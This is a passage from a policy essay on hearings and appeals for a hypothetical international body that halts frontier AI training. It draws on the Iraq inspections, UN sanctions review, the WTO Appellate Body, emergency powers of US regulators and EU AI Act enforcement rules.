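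Having a client made students search harder only when the evidence was going against that client. When three-quarters of the facts they found were unfavourable, students with clients bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Pairs of opposing advocates didn't give the judge a larger number of distinct facts than neutral pairs did.

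When 25% of the facts favoured one side, opposing advocates gave the judge a set in which about 36% did, because the weaker side's advocate had searched longer and presented the favourable results. The extra searching would help to correct misleading initial evidence, but if that evidence was accurate, it would make the stronger side's case look weaker than it was. An AI developer that the enforcement body has flagged starts with the evidence against it, so an adversarial hearing would probably lead to extra searching on its behalf, whether or not it was guilty.

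Lind and colleagues also paired an advocate with a neutral opponent, which might be the usual arrangement if a developer's lawyers faced civil servants who were trying to be fair. The share of evidence favouring the advocate's client then rose from 25% to 33%, from 50% to 60%, and from 75% to 88%. An enforcement body that wanted a balanced hearing might need to appoint somebody to argue for the stop. The experiment was small and used students and an invented case, so the exact percentages mean little for a dispute about AI.

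Appointing advocates has its own drawback. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of psychological research, suggests that arguing for one side distorts how lawyers interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case. A developer's lawyers might sincerely think a dangerous model was safe, and the body's advocate might be equally sure that it was unsafe.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

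Governments alleged a catastrophic threat from Iraq and used force before inspectors had finished checking. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to show that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors returned that month after nearly four years away. Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which the inspectors thought contained little new evidence.

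By mid-March 2003, the UN commission led by Hans Blix had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq had begun to destroy, but no stockpile of banned weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council on 7 March that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. It also concluded that aluminium tubes, which the United States had presented as parts for enriching uranium, were probably meant for rockets. Blix said the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

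The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading countries sent to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group found no militarily significant stockpiles, though it concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. In 2005 an American presidential commission said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about the weapons.

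Independent checks had done more than Iraq's own account to begin correcting the error. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and had secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proper records, so it had trouble proving its innocence when it was largely telling the truth. Specialists at the US Department of Energy had also questioned the claim about the aluminium tubes before the war, but other analysts' view prevailed in the official assessment. A panel that had to hear both groups might have found the weakness in the claim earlier.

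One case can't show how often hearings or inspections prevent mistakes, and people remember Iraq because the accusation turned out to be wrong. Iraq also provides examples of the opposite error. In the 1980s the atomic energy agency inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq declared but missed a secret weapons programme, which it uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

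More time for inspections might not have prevented the invasion either, because the American government had other reasons for wanting a new regime in Iraq. Iraq also probably cooperated as much as it did because an army was gathering on its border. Still, the case shows that several governments can be confident about a catastrophic threat and be wrong, so the size of an alleged danger is no evidence that the danger exists. An enforcement body could use similar inspections without delaying action by stopping a suspicious training run while its experts check it.

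### Rich developers and technical evidence

The main argument that hearings do not improve accuracy is that a rich target can use them to obscure a correct finding. A developer that stands to gain $1.2 billion from a year's delay could spend $100 million on experts and still make a large profit. The experts could raise hundreds of small doubts about the tests without having to prove that the model was safe, and the body's staff would need time to answer each one. Kaplow notes that a party can gain more from influencing a case than its evidence is worth to society, even when the evidence is true, and that tribunals might sometimes do better to commit to ignoring some of it.

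Such a campaign would change the calculation for the 1,000 sites. If expensive lawyers raised the share of violators who win their hearings from 10% to 30%, hearings would be worthwhile only if a missed violation did less than about nine times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Strict limits on pages, witnesses and time would restrict a rich developer more than a poor one, but they might also prevent an innocent developer from fully presenting a complicated explanation.

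A judge with no technical training may be unable to tell which of two confident experts is right about whether a model can design a pathogen. The enforcement body's specialists would understand the evidence much better, but they may have designed the test in dispute, and people are not good at finding faults in their own work.

An expert panel is a reasonable compromise. The American nuclear regulator already uses such panels for contested licences, usually with a lawyer as chair and two technical members. A panel for AI could sit apart from the investigators, question both sides' engineers and order new tests. Ordering new tests suits AI evidence unusually well, because a panel can often repeat a disputed test within days. The developer would have to preserve a copy of the version the body tested, and the panel could confirm that nobody had altered the file by comparing its hash, a short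 code that changes if the contents do.

Repeating a test can show whether the first score was right, but not how likely a model with that score is to cause a catastrophe, which experts disagree about widely. Many panel members would have trained or worked at the same few companies, so they could also make the same mistakes. Courts could still check that the panel was independent and had considered the developer's answer, without having to decide for themselves what the model can do.

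## Do enforcement regimes last longer when their targets can be heard?

A halt to frontier AI might have to last for decades, so an enforcement body would need to keep its members as well as reach the right decisions. Two international regimes suggest how hearings and appeals affect whether a regime lasts. The United Nations froze the money of people it linked to Al-Qaida and gave them almost no hearing, and European courts came close to making the sanctions unworkable in Europe. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had an appeals court so strong that the United States disabled it.

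### Sanctions without a hearing

The Security Council created the sanctions in 1999, first against the Taliban and soon afterwards against Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Council keeps the list. A state proposes a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects. Every country must then freeze the person's assets, refuse them entry and keep weapons from them. The committee gave people no hearing before or after it listed them. For years, people on the list could only ask a government to take up their case, and any one committee member could block their removal.

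The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, a few days after the United States froze his assets. The US government alleged that he had funded Al-Qaida through a charity, which he denied. The European Union copied his name into its own law, and he challenged that law in the EU's courts.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled for Kadi. It accepted that the EU had to freeze his assets without warning, but the EU had never told him what the evidence against him was, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the case. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's law, not the Security Council's decision. They left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again before the three months ran out.

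The UN Charter required European governments to freeze the money of everyone on the list, but EU law could now forbid it. If the courts had kept annulling listings, people under UN sanctions could have banked freely in some of the world's largest financial centres. In January 2010 Britain's Supreme Court also struck down part of the order that implemented the UN list, because it gave people no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

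The Security Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments, and removal still needed the whole committee's agreement. In June 2011 the Council made the Ombudsperson's recommendations much harder to reject.

Kadi used this procedure, and the committee removed him from its list in October 2012, while the EU's appeal in his second case was still pending. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him again and held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have solid evidence behind it. Most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had given the Court evidence to support them.

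### How the Ombudsperson works

A petition can be a simple letter. Petitioners don't need a lawyer, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, though more than half have had one. The Ombudsperson asks the committee's members and other interested states for evidence, then questions the petitioner and writes a report with a recommendation. The test is whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and it doesn't settle whether the original listing was right.

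If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it normally stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them. A single member can also refer the question to the Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. The sanctions remain in force until the Council decides. Members appear never to have defeated a recommendation by either route.

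The case of Lionel Dumont, whom the committee removed in 2025, shows how long each stage can take.

| Stage | Time limit | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| States supply information | Four months, plus up to two more | 28 December 2023 to 28 June 2024 |
| The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and writes the report | Two months, plus up to two more | Report submitted on 28 October 2024 |
| The committee studies the report and meets the Ombudsperson | Begins once translators have finished | Meeting on 23 December 2024 |
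| The sanctions end unless members override the recommendation | 60 days | Removed on 21 February 2025 |

The Ombudsperson at the time was Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia. In one of his half-yearly reports, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) welcomed a change that lets petitioners receive almost the whole report on their case, with only security-sensitive passages removed. The Ombudsperson has 22 arrangements with states for seeing classified evidence, but can't compel a state to supply it. In the two cases that the committee decided in the six months before that letter, seven states did not reply.

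By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33 (Malanjum, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil de sécurité*). It granted at least one more that June (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*). The five cases decided between July 2024 and March 2025 took an average of 405 days from the day the committee received the petition. The petitioner's money stays frozen throughout, so the delay harms innocent petitioners but doesn't weaken the sanctions.

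Refusals have become much more common. Subtracting the running totals in United Nations (2016) and United Nations (2021) from the later totals gives the following figures.

| Period | Petitions decided | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| August 2016 to the 2021 report | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| The 2021 report to March 2025 | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The people with the best cases may have applied first. States may propose names more carefully now that somebody will check them, or the later Ombudspersons may have been stricter. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but they make it hard to argue that the office lets everyone off, and they suggest that the early list contained many names that nobody could justify keeping.

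### Did the Ombudsperson save the sanctions?

The argument that the office helped the sanctions last rests mostly on timing. The Council created the office fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment. It strengthened the office nine months after a lower EU court ruled for Kadi again and pointed out how weak the office was. European states kept carrying out the sanctions. The procedure also gave people with strong cases a way off the list before a court could order their money released.

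Pressure for reform had begun earlier, though. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for fair procedures in 2004, according to a briefing paper, *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures* (2025). *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions by strengthening fair and clear procedures* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) describes a long campaign by a group of states that now includes Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. The Council might have created some kind of review without the Kadi judgments, but they probably made it happen sooner and in a stronger form, because they threatened the sanctions themselves.

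In 2013, the Court of Justice did not treat the Ombudsperson as a substitute for a court, and it kept its power to annul listings. The UN therefore avoided further conflict mainly by taking people off its sanctions list before they won in court.

Kadi's case offers some support for the opposing view, that the courts damaged a regime that had worked and states turned to national lists where they could act alone. The United States kept him on its own list until November 2014, two years after the UN had removed him. In 2016 the EU gave itself the power to list members of Al-Qaida and Islamic State without waiting for the UN. But the American listing of Kadi came before the UN's, so the courts can't have caused it. The same judges review the EU's own listings, so a government would gain very little by moving a name to the EU list to avoid a hearing.

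A better test is to compare the Al-Qaida list with the UN's other sanctions lists, because the Ombudsperson covers only the Al-Qaida list. On 17 June 2011, the day the Council strengthened the office, it also moved the Taliban names to a separate list that the office doesn't cover (United Nations, 2024). Biersteker and van den Herik note that most people and organisations under UN sanctions are on lists outside the office's remit. They can send removal requests to an official known as the focal point, who has never had the Ombudsperson's power to start a removal that takes effect by default. In 2024 the Council improved the focal point procedure in a resolution sponsored by Malta and the United States (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions Lists*).

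Several of these other lists have lasted without an Ombudsperson, including the Taliban list. One ended for political reasons in August 2023, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali, whose government wanted them lifted. So a hearing doesn't seem necessary for a sanctions list to survive. It probably mattered for the Al-Qaida list because many of its targets had money in Europe, where courts could unfreeze it.

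The Ombudsperson has since become harder to rely on. Malanjum resigned with effect from October 2025, after a UN cash shortage had forced him to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner, delayed translations and made his contract less secure. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows that the committee had no chair on that date and that the Council's president was signing the committee's letters. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a rule that passes the chairs' duties to the Council's president if members can't agree on appointments by 1 January. The Council first used this rule in 2025.

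In May 2026 the committee removed seven names from its sanctions list. One was Hassan Ghul, an Al-Qaida courier whom a drone strike had reportedly killed in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). The committee had reviewed his entry in 2021 and kept it. Members may have wanted firm proof of death, but his case suggests that reviews are slow to remove outdated entries when no living petitioner asks for it. The Ombudsperson's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and will continue after that only if the Council agrees to renew it.

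### The appeals court that lost its judges

The WTO's Appellate Body opened in 1995 as one of the strongest international courts ever created. A country that thought another had broken trade rules could take it to a panel of three experts, and the loser could appeal on points of law to three of the Appellate Body's seven members. The ruling became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, whereas under the previous system the loser could block a ruling alone. If the loser refused to comply, the winner could get permission to impose retaliatory tariffs.

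The United States wanted a binding system when it negotiated these rules. It won most of the cases it brought but, like other WTO members, lost most of those it defended. In its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the Office of the United States Trade Representative accused the Appellate Body of ignoring its 90-day deadline, letting its own members finish cases after their terms had expired, and reopening findings of fact. It also objected that the Appellate Body treated its past rulings as precedents and invented obligations that no country had agreed to.

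American officials were angriest about the rulings on anti-dumping duties, the tariffs a country may charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices. They used a method called zeroing, which counted sales below the fair price but gave no credit for sales above it. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the method. American officials thought the treaty allowed it and that the judges were taking away a power Congress would never have given up.

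Every WTO country must agree to each appointment to the Appellate Body, so a single country can keep a seat empty. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one member in 2011 and of another in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration continued the block, and by 2025 the United States had rejected more than 80 proposals to start filling the seats.

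Countries can still appeal, and a panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. A losing country can therefore suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Indonesia did this after it lost a case in 2022 over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

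Part of the system still works. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others created an arrangement that lets them take appeals to arbitrators instead, and it covered 57 WTO members after Britain joined in 2025. The United States, India and Indonesia had not joined. The EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against a country that appeals a ruling when there are no judges to hear the appeal. Some countries settle, or agree in advance not to appeal. But the United States, which did most to empty the court, can still avoid any ruling it dislikes without leaving the WTO.

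### Can a strong court drive members out?

The WTO case suggests that it can, though with some doubt. The complaints came from both American parties over several presidencies, so they were probably not just a pretext for one president's tariffs. But the Trump administration also wanted tariffs that almost any trade court would have ruled illegal, so a more cautious Appellate Body might have lasted only a few years longer. A weak court would have had its own problems. In the 1980s the United States often imposed trade penalties without waiting for a ruling, partly because its opponents could block one.

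Other governments have turned on courts that ruled against them. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. In *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (2016), Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer compared three attempts to restrict a regional court. Southern African leaders suspended their tribunal in 2010 after it ruled for white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. East African governments left their court open but changed its rules, and West African governments rejected a Gambian attempt to limit their court's powers. A court can therefore survive an unpopular judgment, but none of these African courts had ruled against a country as powerful as the United States.

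The targets in the UN and WTO cases were very different. The UN Ombudsperson hears people and organisations with almost no power over the Security Council, whose permanent members lost little when they let a businessman off the sanctions list. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the laws of the WTO's most powerful members. Both are forms of due process, but powerful states have a reason to attack a tribunal only when it binds them.

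Both regimes also relied on other authorities to carry out their decisions, which gave those authorities the power to demand changes. The UN needed European law to freeze European accounts, so European judges could insist on a fairer procedure. The WTO needed governments to change their tariffs and laws. American courts do not enforce WTO rulings against the American government, so no American judge could protect the Appellate Body when the White House turned against it.

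### An AI body that depends on a few countries

An AI enforcement body would probably depend on even fewer members. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%. The body couldn't switch off most large training runs unless the American government, and to a lesser extent the Chinese government, was willing to do it. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, but the real shares would have to be very different to change this conclusion.

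An American developer ordered to stop would go to an American court, much as Kadi went to a European one. Under *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty can't free the American government from constitutional limits, so the court could require a hearing even if the treaty provided none. The developer might also persuade the judge to suspend the order in the meantime. Leaving hearings out of the treaty could therefore move them to a court where the body can't control how long they take or who sees the evidence.

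National courts might leave the body's decisions alone if the body itself gives targets a good hearing. In 1974 Germany's constitutional court reserved the right to check European Community laws against German basic rights. In 1986 it said it would stop doing so as long as the Community's own courts protected those rights well enough. The Court of Justice never deferred to the Ombudsperson in this way, perhaps because the office only made recommendations and states could still overrule them. An AI body that wanted similar deference would probably need an independent panel whose decisions bind it, and even then American judges would have no duty to defer.

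China's courts are much less likely to block an order its government wants to carry out, so its consent would depend mostly on what its leaders thought of the body. Much the same is true of the White House when the accused is the American government rather than a company. Binding judgments against either country would risk a repeat of what happened at the WTO. Giving both a veto, as the MIRI draft does, avoids that risk by making it nearly impossible to rule against them.

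Small changes in either government's patience add up over a long halt. Suppose the regime needs both countries for 20 years, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both stay is

0.98^40 ≈ 45%

The chance rises to about 67% if fair hearings for their companies cut the yearly risk to 1%, and falls to about 20% if binding judgments against the governments raise that risk to 4%. The numbers are invented, and the two countries' choices would not be independent, since one would be unlikely to stay after the other left. But the example still shows why a body might give companies a stronger right of appeal than it gives the states that host them.

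The body would also need a rule for what happens when its appeals panel has no members. If orders lapsed or stayed suspended until someone could hear the appeal, the United States or China could free its own developers from them by refusing to appoint anyone. If orders stayed in force, a powerful country could use the same refusal to keep a rival's company shut down. Letting another official fill an empty seat after a fixed time would remove much of the reward for blocking appointments, if the powerful members accepted the rule before they were involved in a case they might lose.

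## How do regulators stop a danger first and hold the hearing afterwards?

For decades, American food inspectors, bank supervisors and reactor regulators have acted first and given the target a hearing afterwards. Many protections short of a full hearing are also easy to provide. For example, a judge can check the evidence without warning the target, and a tribunal can rule within a week on whether the matter is urgent and leave the other questions for later.

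### Bad poultry, dangerous mines and an indicted banker

The American rule goes back to the Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). City inspectors said that 47 barrels of poultry at a storage company had gone bad, and told the company to hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused and claimed a right to a hearing first. It argued that the city had no need to hurry, because poultry keeps in cold storage, and that destroying the birds would destroy any proof that they were fit to eat.

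The Court ruled for the city. Because bad food endangers lives, the legislature could let inspectors act at once, even if the food could have stayed in storage until a hearing. But the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards. The inspectors would then have to convince a jury that the food was unfit, which gave them a reason to be careful.

The inspectors had also shut the whole warehouse, which usually held about $2 million of goods, until the company gave up the barrels. The Court called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". An AI enforcement body that suspected one training run would also struggle to justify cutting off every other customer in the data centre. The body could address the warehouse company's worry about evidence more easily than Chicago could, because it could stop the run and keep the saved model files for the hearing.

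In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to halting a business. A federal law required the Interior Department to stop a surface mine immediately if an inspector found an imminent danger to the public or a significant, imminent harm to the environment. A hazard counted as a danger if a rational person would not expose himself to it for the time needed to fix it. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the department had to answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless officials had held a public hearing at or near the mine or the operator had waived the hearing.

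The Supreme Court upheld the law. It accepted that inspectors would sometimes stop work at a safe mine, because mistakes happen in any regulatory programme, but it thought the quick review was enough to protect the operator.

A later hearing can come too late to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing. But state law set no date for the later hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days to decide, so the trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held that this violated due process.

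In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), a banker faced a longer wait for a hearing and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. He was the president of a small Iowa bank. In December 1986 he was indicted by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence for a criminal trial. The charge was lying to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him in January without hearing him first. By law it had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60.

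The Court thought even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. It considered how much the delay would hurt the banker, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The grand jury's finding made a mistake less likely, and it had already damaged his reputation, so the suspension would add little further harm.

An AI enforcement body has no grand jury, but a second laboratory could play a similar role by repeating a test that gave worrying results before anyone signs an order. If the second laboratory agreed that the model was dangerous, the body could better justify taking a few weeks over the later hearing. Without that check, the body would be relying on its own staff's reading of their own test, and by the Court's reasoning it would owe the developer a faster decision.

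The FDIC had already used its slower, ordinary procedure against the same man, holding long hearings in the autumn of 1986 on whether to suspend him. The judge withdrew before ruling and the proceedings were never finished, which is partly why the emergency power was useful.

### Fast review and weak evidence

The speed of the later hearing affects how much evidence an enforcement body should need at the start. In Kaplow's rule, p is the chance of harm, H is its size and B is the loss from stopping something harmless. For a temporary stop, B is c × T, where c is what each day costs an innocent target and T is the number of days before a hearing can correct a mistake. Acting first is then worthwhile when

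p × H > (1 − p) × c × T

which means that p has to be above cT / (H + cT).

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger would cause $1 billion in harm (H) and that a mistaken stop costs $1 million a day (c). If a hearing can correct the mistake in five days, the regulator needs only about a 0.5% chance that the target is dangerous to justify stopping it, compared with about 8% if the hearing takes 90 days. A regulator that wants to act on weak evidence should therefore pay for fast hearings.

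But if H is a trillion dollars, the required chance is only about one in 11,000, even with a 90-day wait. Almost any alarm would then justify a stop, and a body that followed the formula literally could stop most of the industry. The formula is more useful for comparing fast and slow hearings than for deciding how much evidence is enough.

### Reactors, pilots and drug distributors

Three American agencies regularly issue emergency orders that take effect before a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and many uses of radioactive material. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines and aircraft. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs.

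| | NRC | FAA | DEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | An emergency in which air safety requires immediate effect | Imminent danger to public health or safety |
| Evidence needed at the start | "Adequate evidence", close to what police need for an arrest | The agency's own finding of an emergency | The agency's own finding, under a stricter definition since 2016 |
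| Who signs | Senior staff | Agency officials | The head of the agency |
| First independent check | A hearing board, if the target asks it to lift the immediate effect | The National Transportation Safety Board, within five days of a petition | A federal court, if the target sues |
| Deadline for a full decision | None fixed | 60 days from the appeal | None fixed |
| Does a challenge suspend the order? | No | Only if the safety board finds no emergency | Only if a court blocks the order |

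A target that wins against any of these agencies gets its licence back but usually gets no money for the time it lost. Some individuals and small businesses can recover their legal fees.

The NRC's rules tend to keep an order in force while it is being challenged. A licensee can ask a hearing board to stop the order from applying immediately, arguing that it rests on suspicion or error, and NRC staff must reply within five days. But if the board agrees, its ruling goes to the commissioners, and the order continues until they decide. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The first reactor didn't restart for about two years, because the owner had to replace managers and retrain staff before the NRC would allow it.

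Because there is no fixed deadline for the hearing, a licensee can be left waiting. In January 1993 the NRC suspended the licence of Oncology Services Corporation, a chain of cancer clinics, after a radioactive source broke off inside a patient, who later died. The company asked for a hearing, but NRC staff persuaded the board hearing the case to put it on hold while investigators finished their work. This was a sensible enough reason for delay, but the agency requesting it had also imposed the suspension.

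Aviation has much tighter deadlines, partly because of Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot. In 1993, when Hoover was in his seventies, the FAA took away his medical certificate after two inspectors at a show thought his mind was failing. Some doctors disagreed. An administrative judge ruled for him, but the safety board overruled the judge, and Hoover didn't get the certificate back until 1995. His supporters then campaigned for a faster review of emergency orders, which Congress created in 2000.

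A pilot who receives an emergency order from the FAA now has 48 hours to petition the National Transportation Safety Board. The board has five days to decide whether there is an emergency and 60 days to decide the whole case. If it finds no emergency, the order no longer binds the pilot while the appeal continues. The board is separate from the FAA, so the FAA doesn't judge its own claim of urgency.

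An FAA emergency order stays in force during an appeal, while an ordinary order doesn't, which gives the agency a reason to call a case an emergency. In 1998 congressional auditors found that months often passed between a violation and the emergency order, though emergency orders made up only a small share of the FAA's enforcement cases. Investigators may need months to discover a danger, so a long gap doesn't prove that the agency invented it. But if the agency has known about a hazard for months, it will have trouble explaining why it couldn't wait another week to hear the pilot.

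The quick review was also seriously limited, because the safety board's first rules for these petitions required its judges to assume that the FAA's allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to an emergency. Such a review would be nearly useless to an AI developer who complained that the testers had misread their results. The judges would have to assume that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, which would obviously be an emergency. It would be better to use the five days to repeat the test.

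### Did Congress cripple the drug suspension orders?

An immediate suspension order from the DEA stops a company from shipping controlled drugs the day the company receives it. The agency used these orders against some of the largest American distributors during the opioid epidemic. In February 2012 it suspended a Cardinal Health warehouse in Florida that had shipped very large amounts of oxycodone to a few pharmacies. A judge blocked the order the next day, then let it take effect later that month. Cardinal settled in May and accepted a two-year suspension at the site.

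Until April 2016, the DEA could suspend a company over an "imminent danger", which the law didn't define. Congress then passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which required the agency to show a substantial likelihood that, without a suspension, there would be an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel argued in a 2017 law review article that this made it almost impossible to suspend a distributor. Distributors sell to pharmacies, which fill doctors' prescriptions, so it is hard to show that one distributor's next shipment poses an immediate threat to anyone.

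The act can't have caused the original fall in suspensions, which ended about a year and a half before it passed. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that immediate suspension orders of all kinds had fallen from 65 in the 2011 fiscal year to 9 in 2014. The DEA's civil cases against distributors, manufacturers, pharmacies and doctors fell from 131 to 40 over the same period.

Former DEA officials blamed the agency's own lawyers, who they said had begun to demand nearly as much proof as a criminal conviction requires. The officials weren't neutral, since they had lost arguments with those lawyers, but their account fits the timing. Florida was also closing many of its "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions for cash, which would have left fewer obvious targets. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had rarely used immediate suspensions between 2013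 and 2017, a period that began three years before the act.

The act may still have made it harder for enforcement to recover. There were so few orders by 2014 that the yearly counts could not fall much further, so they don't show how many suspensions the new definition prevented. The DEA could still suspend companies after the act passed, and in May 2018 it suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor. A federal judge blocked the order within days and the agency withdrew it. An administrative judge recommended in 2019 that the company lose its registration, but the DEA didn't issue its decision to revoke until 2023, nearly four years later, though nothing in the 2016 act required that delay. The company kept shipping in the meantime.

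This history is a warning that an AI enforcement body's own lawyers can make a broad emergency power unusable by asking inspectors for more evidence than the law requires. Outsiders may not notice for years, because orders that are never issued don't lead to court cases.

### What can the European Union do to an AI model?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already stop an AI model first and hear the developer later. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The Commission may talk to the developer before making the request but doesn't have to. It can also fine developers of general-purpose models (broad models like those behind chatbots) up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

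Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach, though the developer has not yet answered it. These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

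The article doesn't require a hearing before or after the measure takes effect, and it doesn't set an end date. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a general right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them, so the Commission might have to invite quick comments or explain why it couldn't. In competition cases, interim measures must have an end date, though the Commission can renew them. These measures can also take months to impose. The Commission sent the chipmaker Broadcom its objections in June 2019 and ordered interim measures nearly four months later, in October. The AI rules allow the Commission to act much faster, but they don't guarantee a wrongly stopped developer a date for review.

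Developers get more protection in an ordinary case that could end in a fine. The Commission first sends its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft gave only 14 days (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The reply can be up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words. Supporting evidence doesn't count towards the limit as long as it is proportionate. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

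The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. In an ordinary case this does little harm, since the developer doesn't have to answer anything before then. But the Commission can impose an interim measure before it opens proceedings. If that measure keeps a model off the market, the developer could lose sales for months before it has any right under these rules to see the evidence.

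Once the file is open, the developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. The members of its confidentiality ring can see nearly everything without redactions, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. If they think the developer itself needs to see a document, they have one week to ask for a version it can read. Even the ring cannot see the internal papers of the Commission or its scientific panel, so if the panel's members disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the developer might never find out.

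Another provision could make a disputed test harder to check. When the Commission tests a model on the developer's systems, it can order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This stops the developer from learning the questions or preparing the model for them. But if the testers make a mistake, the developer has no record of its own to prove it, so the Commission would need to keep complete logs and show them to the experts in the ring. PPC Land reported that a Dutch business association objected to the draft because it gave developers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final rules let developers challenge an expert's independence but add no way to contest the access itself before complying.

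### Does a challenge in the EU courts suspend the measure?

A developer that challenges an EU measure in court usually has to obey it in the meantime. Under the EU treaty (European Union, 2016), court actions don't suspend a measure, though the Court can order a suspension if circumstances require it. The EU General Court, which would normally hear the developer's case first, says judges grant suspensions only in exceptional cases because they presume EU measures to be lawful. To get one, the developer would have to show that its case has some merit, that waiting would do it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost revenue is rarely enough, because the courts assume that money can be repaid.

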